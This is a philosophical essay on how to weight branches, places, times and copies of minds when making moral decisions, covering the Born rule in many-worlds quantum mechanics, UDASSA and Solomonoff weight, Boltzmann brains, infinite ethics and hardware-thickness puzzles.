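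These strategies would look stranger in a single world, where an elitist could end up sacrificing everything for a self who never exists. Everett's elitist knows that the lucky successor will exist. Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, bases a general objection on this difference. Everett's theory makes all the branches real, so an agent can care about the pattern of what happens across them, and no principle of rationality forbids it. He thinks the choice resembles a problem about fairness within a group. Suppose you can leave $1,000 to each of your seven children, or leave $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will is better for six children and worse for none, so a rule like Dominance favours it, yet many people would think it worse because it is unfair.

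Three years before Price's paper, Wallace answered a similar objection from the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga's agent slightly prefers a career in physics to one in music, yet she wants her successors to include both physicists and musicians. Wallace replied that ordinary choices raise the same problem. He might prefer to give his last piece of chocolate to Alice rather than Bob, but prefer most of all to decide by coin toss. His solution is to include the fairness in the description of the outcome, so that "Bob gets it by a fair toss" differs from "Bob gets it because I favoured him". Wallace thought the examples this didn't cover were too contrived to affect everyday decisions.

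The same move works for Price's will if the seventh child's outcome is redescribed as "receives $1,000 while the others receive more". But if it were applied to branches, the value of what happens in one branch would depend on what happens in the others, and a weighted sum is useful only when the branches can be valued separately. Dai had noted the same restriction for measures over possible worlds.

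I think Kent's alternatives face more trouble in practice than his simple examples suggest. After almost any act, there is some branch of tiny weight in which a freak event kills the agent. Someone who always puts the worst-off successor first would find nearly every act equally terrible, and would have to ignore branches below a certain weight. The Born rule also has trouble with such branches, as Kent points out, and this is the problem of Pascal's mugging within a single quantum state. A branch with a weight of 10^−25 and a utility of −10^30 lowers the weighted sum of utilities by 100,000. If there are branches of weight 2^−n and utility −3^n for every large n, the sum doesn't converge.

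Kent also denies that the lack of a branch count supports the Born rule. He imagines people who live in a branching simulation and want to value each successor world equally. They can't, because they don't know how many copies of each world the programmers will make. But the programmers promise to write a number in each world, and the numbers for each outcome always add up to a known total. The only consistent rule the people can follow is to treat these numbers as weights. The numbers still mean nothing, so being the only workable rule is no reason to think it's right. The limit view makes the same distinction between what an agent can do and what it ought to do.

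Greaves could reply that Kent's people don't know how many copies exist, whereas in quantum mechanics there is no fact about how many there are. This difference undermines the egalitarian's claim that equal counting is the ideal, but not strategies that don't need a count. Kent also suggests counting future selves by their distinct states of mind, which might be better defined than branches.

### Not knowing which branch one is in

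*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) defends the Born rule differently, starting from the moment when the instrument has recorded the outcome but Alice hasn't looked. There are now two copies of her in different branches. Each may know the whole quantum state and still not know which branch she is in, so she can assign probabilities to being in each branch without considering how much she cares about them.

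Sebens and Carroll argue from the principle that changes to an observer's surroundings shouldn't affect the probabilities she gives to what a particular instrument shows. They don't start by giving each branch the same probability, though that may seem natural. Suppose a particle has two outcomes with equal amplitudes, and two instruments record them. In one branch, the first instrument shows a heart and the second shows a club. In the other, the first shows a diamond and the second shows a spade.

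Rewiring the second instrument can make the heart appear with the spade and the diamond with the club. The first instrument is unchanged, so the heart is as probable as before. Considering the second instrument alone, the spade is also as probable as before. The heart and the spade now share a branch, so they have the same probability. They must therefore have had the same probability in the original arrangement, where they were in different branches, and that probability is 1/2. The step about the spade requires equal amplitudes, because with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, rewiring would move the spade from the lighter branch to the heavier one. The full argument also covers unequal weights and leads to the Born rule.

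If this works, it supplies the link between measure and experience that Finney asserted. Sebens and Carroll also derive advice for Alice before the measurement, when she has nothing to be uncertain about. Greaves had discussed a similar argument earlier, on which Alice should adopt, before the measurement, the strategy her successors will have reason to follow before they see the result. Greaves agreed that the argument works but thought it obscured the real reason for Alice's choice. On Greaves's view, Alice refuses to sign the form because she cares about the successor who would have to eat the olives, not because her successors will briefly be unsure which branch they are in.

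Price doubts that uncertainty about oneself can settle how to treat a group. If you are making a choice that affects several children and want them to be as happy as possible overall, learning that you will be reborn as one of them doesn't require you to maximize your own expected happiness instead. Alice is in a similar position if she cares about everybody in both branches. And once she looks and sees "up", she is no longer uncertain, so the 0.1 can't be her probability of being in the down branch, but she can still ask how much the people there matter.

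### People in low-weight branches

Suppose a doctor can start a machine that measures our particle. In the up branch, which has weight 0.9, the machine saves one patient, and in the down branch, which has weight 0.1, it kills five. If we weight lives by branch, starting it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 lives, so the doctor should do it. If we count each person equally whatever the branch's weight, starting it saves one and kills five, a net loss of four lives. The results differ mainly because the first method gives the five deaths only a tenth of the weight that the second does.

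One answer is that low weight dilutes a life, so a person in a low-weight branch counts for less. When the up branch splits into nine, each resident has nine successors. If they all counted in full, the split would multiply the branch's population by nine. On the view that more good lives are better, switching on a radioactive source could then do more good than curing a disease. If the lives were miserable, switching it on would be a terrible crime. With dilution, each of the nine successors counts for 0.1, so together they count for 0.9, the same as before the split. Ordinary matter causes branching all the time, so without some rule like this, the effects of extra branching could outweigh everything else an act does.

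An impartialist, who thinks everybody's suffering counts equally, will object that pain doesn't feel fainter in a low-weight branch. The five patients have complete lives and fears, and Greaves herself says they are as real as anyone. Price argues that we ordinarily discount an unlikely harm because it probably won't happen to anybody, and that this reason doesn't apply when the victims certainly exist.

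In Price's example, a shark bites off a swimmer's leg and a hospital offers to replace it. The swimmer then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take a leg from the copy. This makes him far less willing to go ahead. Price finds that his discomfort is no weaker if the injured copy is in another branch with very low weight. The reaction may be partly about using somebody for spare parts, which people object to at any probability. But it is evidence that a low weight doesn't make a victim seem unimportant.

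The impartialist has a difficulty too, because she can compare one saved patient with five victims only by treating "up" and "down" as single branches, and nothing in the physics singles out those two units. Each is already a vast and indefinite number of slightly different branches, so the patient and the victims are each many people. She can't get the comparison of one with five by counting each person in full, because there is no fact about how many people there are.

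This still doesn't show that weight measures how much a person matters. Kent describes two simulated universes that give different reasons to care three times as much about one outcome as about the other. In the first, the programmers run three copies of the world with that outcome and one copy of the alternative. In the second, they run one copy of each but make all feelings three times as intense after that outcome. The first reason assumes that copies count separately, and the second assumes that intensity can vary without anyone noticing. Kent then describes a third universe, where the programmers merely write the weights as numbers in the sky, which gives nobody a reason to care about them.

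The dilution answer has to add that branch weight is a third kind of quantity that matters morally, besides number of copies and intensity of feeling. Weight can't be a number of copies, because no such number exists, and nobody claims that it is an intensity of feeling. The best evidence for this third kind of quantity is that weight behaves well when branches split. That makes it the most convenient measure for an impartial agent, and I find it hard to name a rival that does as well. But an impartialist can accept that weight is convenient and still deny that it explains why a person's pain should count for less.

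### Half the branches or an even chance of everything

An agent may also think that weight matters but not care in direct proportion to it. Losing half the branches by weight for certain has the same expected loss of weight as a 1/2 chance of losing them all, so an agent whose care is proportional to weight is indifferent between the two. Somebody who wants humanity to survive somewhere will much prefer the certain loss of half.

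The options differ only if the 1/2 chance comes from ignorance about something that is the same in every branch, rather than from a quantum measurement. For example, whether the world is destroyed might depend on whether a certain distant digit of π is odd, which the agent doesn't know. A quantum coin that destroys the world on tails would destroy it in half the branches by weight, which is the first option.

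We can represent the preference by valuing the square root of the total weight that survives. Losing half the branches leaves a value of √0.5, or about 0.71, while the gamble has an expected value of 0.5. The agent has to apply the square root to the total weight, not to each branch's weight. Otherwise the nine-way split would raise the value of the up branch from √0.9, about 0.95, to 9 × √0.1, about 2.85, and the agent would have a reason to cause pointless splits. Greaves makes a related point about squaring the weights, where the advice would also depend on how one divides the branches.

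A drawback of using the total is that the value of saving people in one branch depends on what happens in the other. If everyone in the up branch is safe, saving the down branch raises the value from √0.9 to 1, a gain of about 0.05. If everyone in the up branch is doomed, saving the down branch raises the value from 0 to √0.1, a gain of about 0.32. The people in the down branch therefore matter about six times as much when everybody else dies. That seems reasonable if the aim is to preserve something like a species or a language, which would be terrible to lose altogether. It is much less attractive for pain, because a patient in agony has the same claim to relief whether or not people in a branch she can never reach are comfortable.

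In most decisions, this agent would behave almost exactly like one whose care is proportional to weight. When an act affects only a tiny share of the total weight, the relevant part of the square-root curve is so short that it is nearly straight. The two agents disagree only when a large share of the weight is at stake.

### A thousand measurements

If we repeat the measurement with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 a thousand times, the results form a record of 1,000 ups and downs, and every one of the 2^1,000 possible records occurs in some branch. The Born weight of a record is the product of a factor of 0.9 for each up and a factor of 0.1 for each down. A record with 900 ups and 100 downs has a weight of about 2^−469, and one with 500 of each has a weight of about 2^−1,737.

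The records with between 870 and 930 ups have more than 99.8% of the Born weight, but more than 99.8% of the records have between 450 and 550 ups. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) argues more generally that, by simple counting, almost all the physicists in the multiverse see results that contradict the Born rule. The paper doesn't recommend counting, but it finds nothing in the many-worlds theory that privileges the Born weights either.

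Greaves hopes that a caring measure can also explain why our experiments support quantum mechanics. An agent who, before the experiments, cared about branches in proportion to their Born weight would have bet on roughly 900 ups. Greaves argues that such an agent should treat seeing 900 ups as confirmation, just as somebody in a single world would, though she calls this a conjecture. Kent objects that the reasoning works equally well for everybody, whatever results they see. A physicist who sees 500 ups and doesn't know the weights will infer that both are 0.5. By those weights, branches like hers contain nearly all the importance, so she too will regard her theory as confirmed. In Kent's universe with intensified feelings, the branches that deserve the most care contain only a tiny minority of the observers, so a reason to care about a branch is not always a reason to expect to be in it.

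Under the limit view, an agent of finite complexity can adopt either way of weighting records. One short program computes the Born weights by multiplying together a factor of 0.9 for each up and 0.1 for each down. Another gives every record the same weight of 2^−1,000 by using a factor of 0.5 for each result. Counting records avoids the problem with counting branches, because a record is a list of 1,000 results. Both programs are much shorter than any that could describe a human being's values, and by the dominance theorem, both weightings stay below the ceiling that Solomonoff weight sets. If anything, equal weighting has the slightly shorter program. Someone who prefers the Born weights therefore needs a reason unrelated to what a finite agent can compute.

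The tracking view faces a different problem here, because Born weight and Solomonoff weight can differ. A program can compress a typical record of 900 ups and 100 downs because it is mostly ups. The formula Kent gives for biased coins puts the compressed length at about 469 bits, so the record's Solomonoff weight is near 2^−469, about the same as its Born weight. A typical record with 500 of each outcome has no such pattern, so its shortest program has to spell out nearly all the results. That takes about 1,000 bits, so the record's Solomonoff weight is near 2^−1,000, which is 2^737 times its Born weight.

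The gap exists because Solomonoff weight depends only on the pattern in the record, while Born weight also depends on how the experimenter prepared the particle. A record of 1,000 downs has a Born weight of about 2^−3,322, and a record of 1,000 ups has about 2^−152. Short programs of about equal length produce both records, so their Solomonoff weights are similar and far larger than either Born weight. If the experimenter switches to a particle with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, every record has a Born weight of 2^−1,000, but the Solomonoff weights don't change.

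An agent who already cares by Born weight can ignore this disagreement, because all the records with exactly 500 ups have a combined Born weight of only about 2^−742. But there are about 2^995 of these records, which nearly makes up for the small Solomonoff weight of each. Their combined Solomonoff weight is roughly the same as that of all the records with exactly 900 ups, so an agent who cares by Solomonoff weight would prepare about as carefully for 500 ups as for 900.

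A long history of earlier experiments would help, because the shortest program for that history would probably contain the Born rule and could use it to describe the next 1,000 results. A record with 500 ups would then require an exception to the rule, like the voice in Benya's thought experiment. But if the exception took 100 bits to describe, the group's share would still be about 2^−100, which is 2^642 times its share under the Born rule.

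## Places and times within one large universe

A quantum state comes with branch weights that add up to 1. Physics supplies nothing similar for the places in an infinite space or the years in an endless future, so an agent who wants to weight them needs another source for the weights. The problem may well be real. In *On infinite ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it a very live hypothesis that we share the universe with infinitely many observers.

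Weighting whole universes doesn't help when a single universe contains infinitely many people. Suppose ours contains infinitely many people with good lives, and its laws and starting state take 300 bits to describe, so its Solomonoff weight is about 2^−300. Each life then counts for that fraction of its usual value, but the total is still infinite, and rescuing or murdering someone doesn't change it.

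An agent whose act affects finitely many people can still add up the differences it makes. But an infinite universe may contain infinitely many people almost exactly like the agent, who face the same choice and reason the same way. Carlsmith points out that, on several decision theories, the agent should then treat one donation as infinitely many. Together, these donations save infinitely many lives, but infinitely many families give up a holiday, and we can't determine whether that is a good exchange by adding up the gains and losses.

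### Bits for the laws and bits for the pointer

UDASSA gives weights to observer-moments as well as to universes. An observer-moment is a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The name is short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", and the universal distribution is Solomonoff weight. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* gives the assumption as: you should think of your present observer-moment as a random choice from all observer-moments. The heavier a moment is, the more you should expect to be in it.

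A moment's weight depends on the programs that output a description of it. Finney suspects that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a whole universe, and the other, the pointer, finds the moment within it. The weight is then roughly

2^−(bits for the laws + bits for the pointer).

For example, it takes about 100 bits to single out one of 10^30 places. In our 300-bit universe, a moment with a 100-bit pointer weighs about 2^−400, and one with a 110-bit pointer weighs about a thousandth as much. If the pointers are prefix-free, Kraft's inequality applies to them as it does to programs, so all the moments in the universe together weigh at most about 2^−300, even if there are infinitely many.

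These weights favour some places over others. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who defended UDASSA in 2011, accepted that an observer near a very easily described landmark would get more weight than one far from anything notable. This gives people an odd reason to build landmarks. Christiano doubted that a giant black hole would be easy enough to describe to count as such a landmark.

As with whole worlds, a finite total weight doesn't guarantee a finite total value. Carlsmith considers a line of people whose happiness doubles with every extra bit in their pointers. The doubling cancels the discount, so each person adds the same amount and the sum is infinite. It would still be infinite if everyone were a million times happier. Carlsmith discusses a reply, which he credits partly to Christiano, that a single moment can't contain an unlimited amount of happiness. He considers this a dodge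 because it rejects the example instead of dealing with it. Still, the reply is more plausible about moments than about lives, which can last any length of time.

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai posted the first description of UDASSA in January 1999, on the mailing list where he and Finney later argued about measure. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) adopted it as his model of everything that exists. The wiki page *UDASSA* suggests that Christiano then reinvented it. Dai recalls in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* that he had given it up by then.

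Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, explains why with a game. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer that you will never leave. He throws a ten-sided die and will support your family if you correctly guess whether it landed on 0. Whenever it does, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. Across the ten possible rolls, 91 of the 100 copies of you follow a 0, so a randomly chosen copy should be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. Yet guessing 0 gets your family support on only one roll in ten, so you should guess that it landed on something else.

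The game shows that the weights of observer-moments are the wrong guide when the prize goes to somebody else. It leaves open whether those weights measure how much each moment's own joy or pain should count.

Another objection concerns universes that no program can generate. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, admits that UDASSA gives zero weight to any device that can tell whether any given program will halt. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, feared that somebody would build UDASSA into an AI, which could then never accept that such a device exists, whatever it observed. The problem looks worse when UDASSA is used as a rule for care, because the suffering of anyone living in a universe with uncomputable laws would count for nothing.

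### Boltzmann brains

Physicists expect our universe eventually to run down into a thin, disordered gas. Given unlimited time, drifting particles will occasionally form a Boltzmann brain, a working brain with exactly your present memories that falls apart a moment later. Ordinary people can live only in the finite period before the universe runs down, but the later period never ends, so infinitely many Boltzmann brains would share your present experience. If every observer-moment counted equally, you would almost certainly be one of them.

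Matolcsi argued in 2026 that UDASSA avoids this conclusion because the pointers to Boltzmann brains are too long. If your brain has N atoms, the gas goes through something like 2^N arrangements before one matches it. Stating when that happens takes about N bits, and N is roughly 10^26. The matching copy then has about 2^−N of the universe's weight, too little to matter. Adding the later copies makes little difference if they appear at unremarkable times, because only about one moment in 2^N contains one.

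A reader called Kaarel found a much shorter pointer. It starts with the pointer to the ordinary you and then adds an instruction to find the first copy of the same mind in the later chaos. The pointer no longer has to state the time, because the program can search for the copy. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the first Boltzmann copy has 2^−20, or about a millionth, of your ordinary weight. (The hundredth or the billionth copy needs a few more bits to say which one it is. By Kraft's inequality, all the copies that one can find this way together weigh at most about a millionth too.)

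Matolcsi accepted the correction. He thought a millionth was still small enough to ignore, especially since nobody can do much for a Boltzmann brain, but he found this way of setting the weight unreasonable. Kaarel also worried that a universal computer could search the later chaos by default, in which case the ordinary you would need the longer pointer. Such a computer might take only about 20 bits to describe, and no observation would ever correct the resulting bias toward Boltzmann brains.

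Boltzmann brains may be irrelevant to an altruist, whatever their weight. In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024) imagines that you have to bet on whether you are a Boltzmann brain, and that everyone with your present experience will bet the same way. If you care equally about all of their winnings, you should bet that you are a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain vanishes before it can spend anything, so Adlam thinks you could reasonably ignore its winnings and bet that you aren't one. This argument doesn't depend on the length of the pointer. The weights matter more for what you should expect than for whom you should help.

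### Moments picked at random

Matolcsi also worried about our place in the quantum state. A pointer to our branch has to specify the results of all the quantum measurements we have seen. There are so many results, and they look so random, that the pointer must be extremely long. If moments with long pointers had little weight even when taken together, we ought to suspect that a short hidden program produces results that only look random. A constant of nature whose digits went on forever without a pattern would be suspicious for the same reason.

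He repairs this by giving weight to simple probability distributions, which then divide it among the moments. Suppose the distribution for a thousand tosses of a fair coin takes 50 bits to describe. Its weight is then 2^−50, divided equally among 2^1,000 possible records, so each record gets 2^−1,050. Any one record has almost no weight, but the patternless ones together have nearly all of the 2^−50, so nobody should be surprised to see one of them.

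This changes less than it seems to, because a universal computer can already read a 50-bit instruction followed by 1,000 bits that spell out the record, which gives each record the same weight, 2^−1,050. More generally, the mixture of all such distributions agrees with ordinary Solomonoff weight to within a constant factor. Christiano told a critic in 2011 that random processes have about as much total weight as deterministic ones. The original worry was therefore mistaken, since Solomonoff weight never discounted long pointers much when they are taken together.

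The repaired version includes one distribution that spreads its weight evenly over the universe's first 100 billion years and another that spreads it over the first 3^^^3 years. The second puts nearly all its weight on the period of chaos. Matolcsi replies that most Boltzmann brains experience only noise, so anyone with orderly experiences has overwhelming evidence of not being one. He concludes that he can care astronomically little about the possibility that he is one.

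But Kaarel's instruction works on distributions too. It can take any distribution that covers your ordinary moments and replace each moment with its first copy in the later chaos. The new distribution takes only about 20 more bits to describe, so the copies get back their millionth of the weight.

### Year one billion

Dates need pointers as well, and they show more clearly what using UDASSA as a rule for care would involve. In an online discussion of how to weight infinitely many positions in a program that runs forever, one participant preferred to number the positions and weight each by the inverse square of its number. Another wanted to use Solomonoff weight again, so that a single standard of simplicity would apply to both universes and positions.

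To compare the two, we can number the years from the start of the universe. The inverse-square rule gives year n a weight of about 0.61/n², and these weights add up to 1. Year 983,472,615 gets only about 3% more weight than year 1,000,000,000.

Year one billion gets far more Solomonoff weight than a year of similar size whose number has no short description. A program can print a 1 followed by nine zeros with a short instruction, but it has to spell out the other number. Suppose the short instruction takes 17 bits, while spelling out the other number takes about 30 bits, plus perhaps 7 to mark where it ends. Year one billion then gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the other year. It even gets eight times the weight of year 7,392, if that number takes 20 bits.

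An agent who cared in proportion to these weights would let half a million people die in year 983,472,615 to save one person in year one billion. The favoured dates also depend on the unit of time. A billion years is about 3.16 × 10^16 seconds, which isn't a round number. Choosing units from fundamental physics would only favour other dates. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this to the people of an ordinary year.

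The differences mostly disappear over long periods. With the same figures, the 200 million years around year one billion together weigh nearly 200 times as much as that year alone, so someone planning for whole eras would hardly notice the extra weight on round-numbered years. This makes the weights less harmful, but it gives no reason to want them.

The inverse-square rule avoids the spikes, but it leaves only about 0.06% of the total weight for all years after the first thousand. Solomonoff weighting gives remote dates more weight. By the dominance theorem, a year's Solomonoff weight never falls below a fixed fraction of its inverse-square weight. For years like 10^100, the inverse-square weight is a vanishingly small fraction of the Solomonoff weight.

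### Ignoring dates

Both rules conflict with a long tradition in ethics. Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that, from an impartial point of view, when somebody lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save in 1928, and he thought it indefensible to care less about later enjoyments and blamed a weak imagination. Derek Parfit calculated that if we discount deaths by 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

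Parfit also imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. An agent who cares a million times more about pain in year one billion seems to have the same problem.

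Discounting for risk is compatible with all of these arguments. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit 1,000 years away is less valuable because there may be nobody to receive it. This discount reflects a belief about what will happen, and it keeps the expected number of years humanity survives finite, at about 1,000. It doesn't keep that number finite for an agent who assigns even a small fixed probability to people existing forever.

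For an endless future, equal treatment leads to a mathematical difficulty. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ranking of infinite futures can satisfy three attractive conditions, where each future lists how well off every generation is:

- Swapping the levels of finitely many generations makes a future neither better nor worse.
- Making one generation better off and none worse off makes a future better.
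- The ranking is continuous. If a series of futures are all exactly as good as X, and they approach a future Z so that the largest gap for any generation shrinks to zero, then Z is exactly as good as X.

For example, a future could have one generation at level 0, another at level 1, and others at every fraction in between. Suppose the generation at 0 rises to 1, the one at 1 drops to 0.999, the one at 0.999 drops to 0.998, and so on, until the one at 0.001 drops to 0. This only rearranges the levels of 1,001 generations, so the new future is exactly as good as the old one.

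The same thing works with steps as small as we like. In the limit, the generation at 0 rises to 1 and no other generation loses anything. Continuity implies that this is no improvement, which contradicts the second condition.

Any set of positive weights with a finite total satisfies the last two conditions, as long as there is a limit on how well off a generation can be. Such weights avoid the contradiction by giving up equal treatment. If we score futures with ordinary numbers, we can't keep equal treatment by dropping continuity instead, because Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such score can satisfy the first two conditions.

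Another option is to accept that some futures can't be ranked. One can add up the value in each future year by year and prefer the one that eventually stays ahead, but this gives no answer if neither does. Carlsmith discusses a spatial version, which compares the value inside a growing sphere. It counts every place equally but makes distances matter. Under this rule, pulling an infinite line of happy planets an inch closer together would justify creating any finite number of hellish ones, even though nobody on the happy planets would notice the move.

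The agent must also decide what to weight, such as days or whole lives. In another of Carlsmith's cases, infinitely many immortal people start out happy, but person 1 becomes permanently sad on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on. On any given day, only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, yet every person is happy for finitely many days and then sad forever. Carlsmith judges by lives and thinks this is worse than the reverse, in which everyone starts out sad and people become permanently happy one by one.

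Even if we weight moments, whether this world is mostly sad depends on the weights we choose. Suppose that each person gets half the weight of the one before, each day gets half the weight of the day before, and we multiply the two. Sad moments then have two thirds of the total weight. If each person instead gets nine tenths of the weight of the one before, with the day weights unchanged, the sad share drops to about 18%. Both rules are simple and have finite totals, but the world is mostly sad only under the first.

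### Where unequal weights come from

An agent's values may favour some dates over others. People often care more about their grandchildren's century than about one in the distant future, and they may think they have special duties to people they know. Anyone who holds such a view has to defend it on moral grounds against the arguments of Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit. They can't defend it by saying that an endless future has no finite sum, because they could hold the same preference just as strongly if the world were certain to end in 500 years.

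The mathematics of infinite totals gives a different reason, which applies even to somebody whose values are completely impartial. Diamond's theorem shows that a continuous ranking that always counts a gain to one generation as an improvement must treat some generations unequally, but it doesn't specify which ones. She could discount by 1% a year from now on, treat the first trillion years alike and start discounting then, or prefer round-numbered years. The theorem is therefore no argument for Solomonoff weight in particular.

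An agent's finite complexity constrains it much less than either of these. The earlier agent with 1,000 bits of values can single out almost any year whose number has up to about 300 digits. It can also give equal weight to each of the first 10^100 years, since that rule is very short. A finite mind therefore need not discount within any period that people are likely to plan for. This fits the limit view well, because even if the ceiling on year one billion is a million times higher than the ceiling on an ordinary year nearby, both are far above any weight the agent would want to give.

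### Which pointer is shortest?

Carlsmith objects to weighting people by simplicity even when the weights are clear. He imagines an endless row of rooms, each with one person inside and a binary number on the door, and gives each person a weight that halves with every extra digit. (The weights in his example don't actually have a finite total. The number of possible door numbers doubles with each digit, so each length from two digits up adds another 1/4. A pointer also needs bits to mark where the number ends.)

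A standard code that includes those bits gives room 1 a weight of 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 a weight of 1/8 each, rooms 4 to 7 a weight of 1/32 each, and so on, for a total of 1. Carlsmith's objection still holds. One happy person in room 1 balances one equally unhappy person in each of the other rooms. If only four people exist, all of them happy and in rooms 100 to 103, moving them to rooms 1 to 4 makes their happiness count 1,600 times as much, though their lives feel the same.

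Carlsmith's more basic doubt is that we have no idea what the shortest pointers are, though nobody thinks they are door numbers. In his coin-toss case, God creates ten identical people in ten rooms if a coin lands heads. The rooms are numbered from left to right with the first ten primes. From right to left, they contain larger and larger hats. Every second hat has a pigeon on it, and each pigeon sings a less popular Britney Spears song than the one before. The third pigeon from the right will one day invent artificial general intelligence. If the coin lands tails, God creates 90 rooms with a similar arrangement, except that the pigeons' neurons are gold and twice as thick.

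One of these people wakes up and wonders how the coin landed. If each of the 100 possible people counts equally, the probability of heads is 1/10. If the person should stick to the coin's own chances, it is 1/2. UDASSA gives an answer only if we know whether the shortest pointer uses primes, hats, songs or something else, and how many bits it takes for each person. Carlsmith says that in ordinary uses of probability, a rough calculation is at least a simplified version of the ideal one, but with UDASSA he feels that he is just making something up.

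The same ignorance affects care. To apply UDASSA, a doctor who can treat only one of the ten people would have to know which of them has the shortest pointer. Since nothing she knows favours any of them, she might reasonably weigh their interests equally, but only because of her ignorance. If she learned that the person beside the inventive pigeon had the shortest pointer, she should prefer that person under UDASSA, and Carlsmith would call this a form of prejudice.

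He also questions whether programs divide neatly into laws and a pointer. The shortest program might use the same bits for both, for example by reading the code for the laws a second time as coordinates. And if simple pointers get so much more weight, he wonders why he isn't a quark, which ought to be easier to specify in the language of physics than a human observer. Finney had noticed a similar problem, that his principle seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, so he restricted it to things whose nature and complexity resemble our own. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Solomonoff weight.

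### Does reason favour any weights?

Adlam's argument would apply even if somebody found the shortest pointers. She distinguishes two ways of being unsure where or when you are. Somebody who wakes without an alarm doesn't know the time, but a physical process determined how long they slept, and evidence about that process can show which guesses are reasonable. But suppose you have an identical duplicate and don't know which of the two you are. Both certainly exist, and no process put "you" in one body rather than the other. Adlam concludes that no fact makes one assignment of probabilities more correct than another.

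Betting can't independently test the probabilities. The duplicates are in the same state of mind and have to follow the same strategy, so we can judge a strategy only by how they all do. To add up their winnings, we have to decide how much each one's winnings matter, and that decision fixes the best betting odds without any experiment. With two duplicates, the odds are even if we count them equally and three to one if we count one three times as much as the other. The probabilities therefore only reflect how much we decided to care about each duplicate, and Adlam compares them to Greaves's caring measure.

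The usual reply is that you should give the duplicates equal probabilities if you have no reason to favour one. Adlam answers that this rule depends on how you divide up the possibilities. The outcomes of a die roll can be divided into "1" and "not 1", but it would be a mistake to give each a probability of one half. The symmetry of the throw justifies using six outcomes instead, but no throw takes place with duplicates, so nothing makes one division the correct one.

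Adlam says that nobody is rationally obliged to care about a group of identical observers in any particular way, though they could still be morally obliged to. If she is right, neither UDASSA's weights nor equal weights for every observer are the expectations that any rational observer must have. For the doctor facing ten identical patients, there may be no fact about which of them she would most likely be, but she may still have good moral reasons not to choose by the number on the door.

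## Copies of one mind on thicker or repeated hardware

Adlam's duplicates have separate bodies, so there are clearly two of them. But if a mind is a computer program, it may be unclear how many copies are running. A computer could simulate a person on wires and circuits two atoms thick. If somebody sliced the whole machine down the middle, there would be two computers with circuits one atom thick, both running the same simulation, and the person inside would notice nothing.

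Christiano presented this case in 2011 as one of three problems that UDASSA solves. If the thick computer counts for as much as the two thin ones together, some computers count for more than others that run the same simulation, and he saw no way to compare different kinds of hardware without arbitrary choices. If it doesn't, slicing a computer in half has moral value, which he thought was even worse. It would then matter exactly when one computer becomes two. The layers might already have been able to run independently before the cut. And if two separate computers compared their states every so often and self-destructed if they differed, it would be odd for this check to turn two people into one.

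UDASSA gives a person on the thick computer twice the weight of the same person on a thin one. Suppose the world's laws take 300 bits to specify and a pointer to the person on a thin computer takes 200, so that the person's present moment weighs about 2^−500. On the thick computer, two 500-bit programs can read the same moment, one from each layer, so their combined weight is 2 × 2^−500 = 2^−499. Slicing the machine changes neither program, so the total stays the same.

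By the same reasoning, wires that are twice as thick in both directions have four times the weight. If wires a million atoms thick give a person a million times the weight, an agent who cares about people in proportion to these weights would let half a million people on the thinnest wires die to save that person. The wiki page *UDASSA* mentions the related complaint that big people would matter more. Albert's example of an agent who cares more about the branches in which he is fatter was a joke about branch weight, but UDASSA does seem to favour larger observers.

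Dai answered a similar complaint in the thread *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007). Dai's reply was that UDASSA may imply that, other things being equal, you should want a unique and easily found arrow pointing at you, but that you shouldn't necessarily build one. The resources might do more good elsewhere, and nobody knows how much weight an arrow would add. This reply is weaker for wires, because doubling a wire's thickness is supposed to double the weight.

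A factor of two in weight is also only one bit, and changing the universal computer can shift a weight by far more. A defender can reply that the two layers are neighbours in the same world, so any ordinary universal computer will need pointers of about the same length to locate them. That is plausible for the two halves of one machine, but it helps much less in comparing a copper computer with a living brain, where Christiano feared arbitrary choices.

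### Coordinates, or instructions for following a mind

One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that thickness matters at all. The calculation above assumes that the pointer is a plain coordinate, but it could be a program that finds the computer at an early time and then follows it. Suppose the thick computer will lose a layer if a coin lands heads. If the pointer is a plain coordinate, heads halves the person's weight, so the person should expect tails at odds of two to one. A program that follows the computer hardly needs to change when the computer gets thinner, so the weight stays about the same and the odds are even.

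If somebody slices the computer into two layers, however, the program needs an extra bit to specify which layer to follow, so each gets half the original weight. How much the person on one layer matters would then depend, awkwardly, on what happened to the other layer. If a technician melts one layer down, the remaining layer keeps the full weight, but if the technician cuts it off and leaves it running, the remaining layer keeps only half.

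The same uncertainty affects ordinary copying. Christiano assumed that a pointer to either of two copies is about as long as a pointer to an uncopied person, which gives the pair twice the weight. But if the program has to find the original first and then choose between the copies, they share the weight of one person.

*UDASSA* raises this question about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. The chance of heads when she wakes is 1/3 if all three possible awakenings take equally many bits to specify, and 1/2 if one bit gives the coin's result and a second is needed only to choose between the two tails awakenings. The wiki page doesn't decide between these answers.

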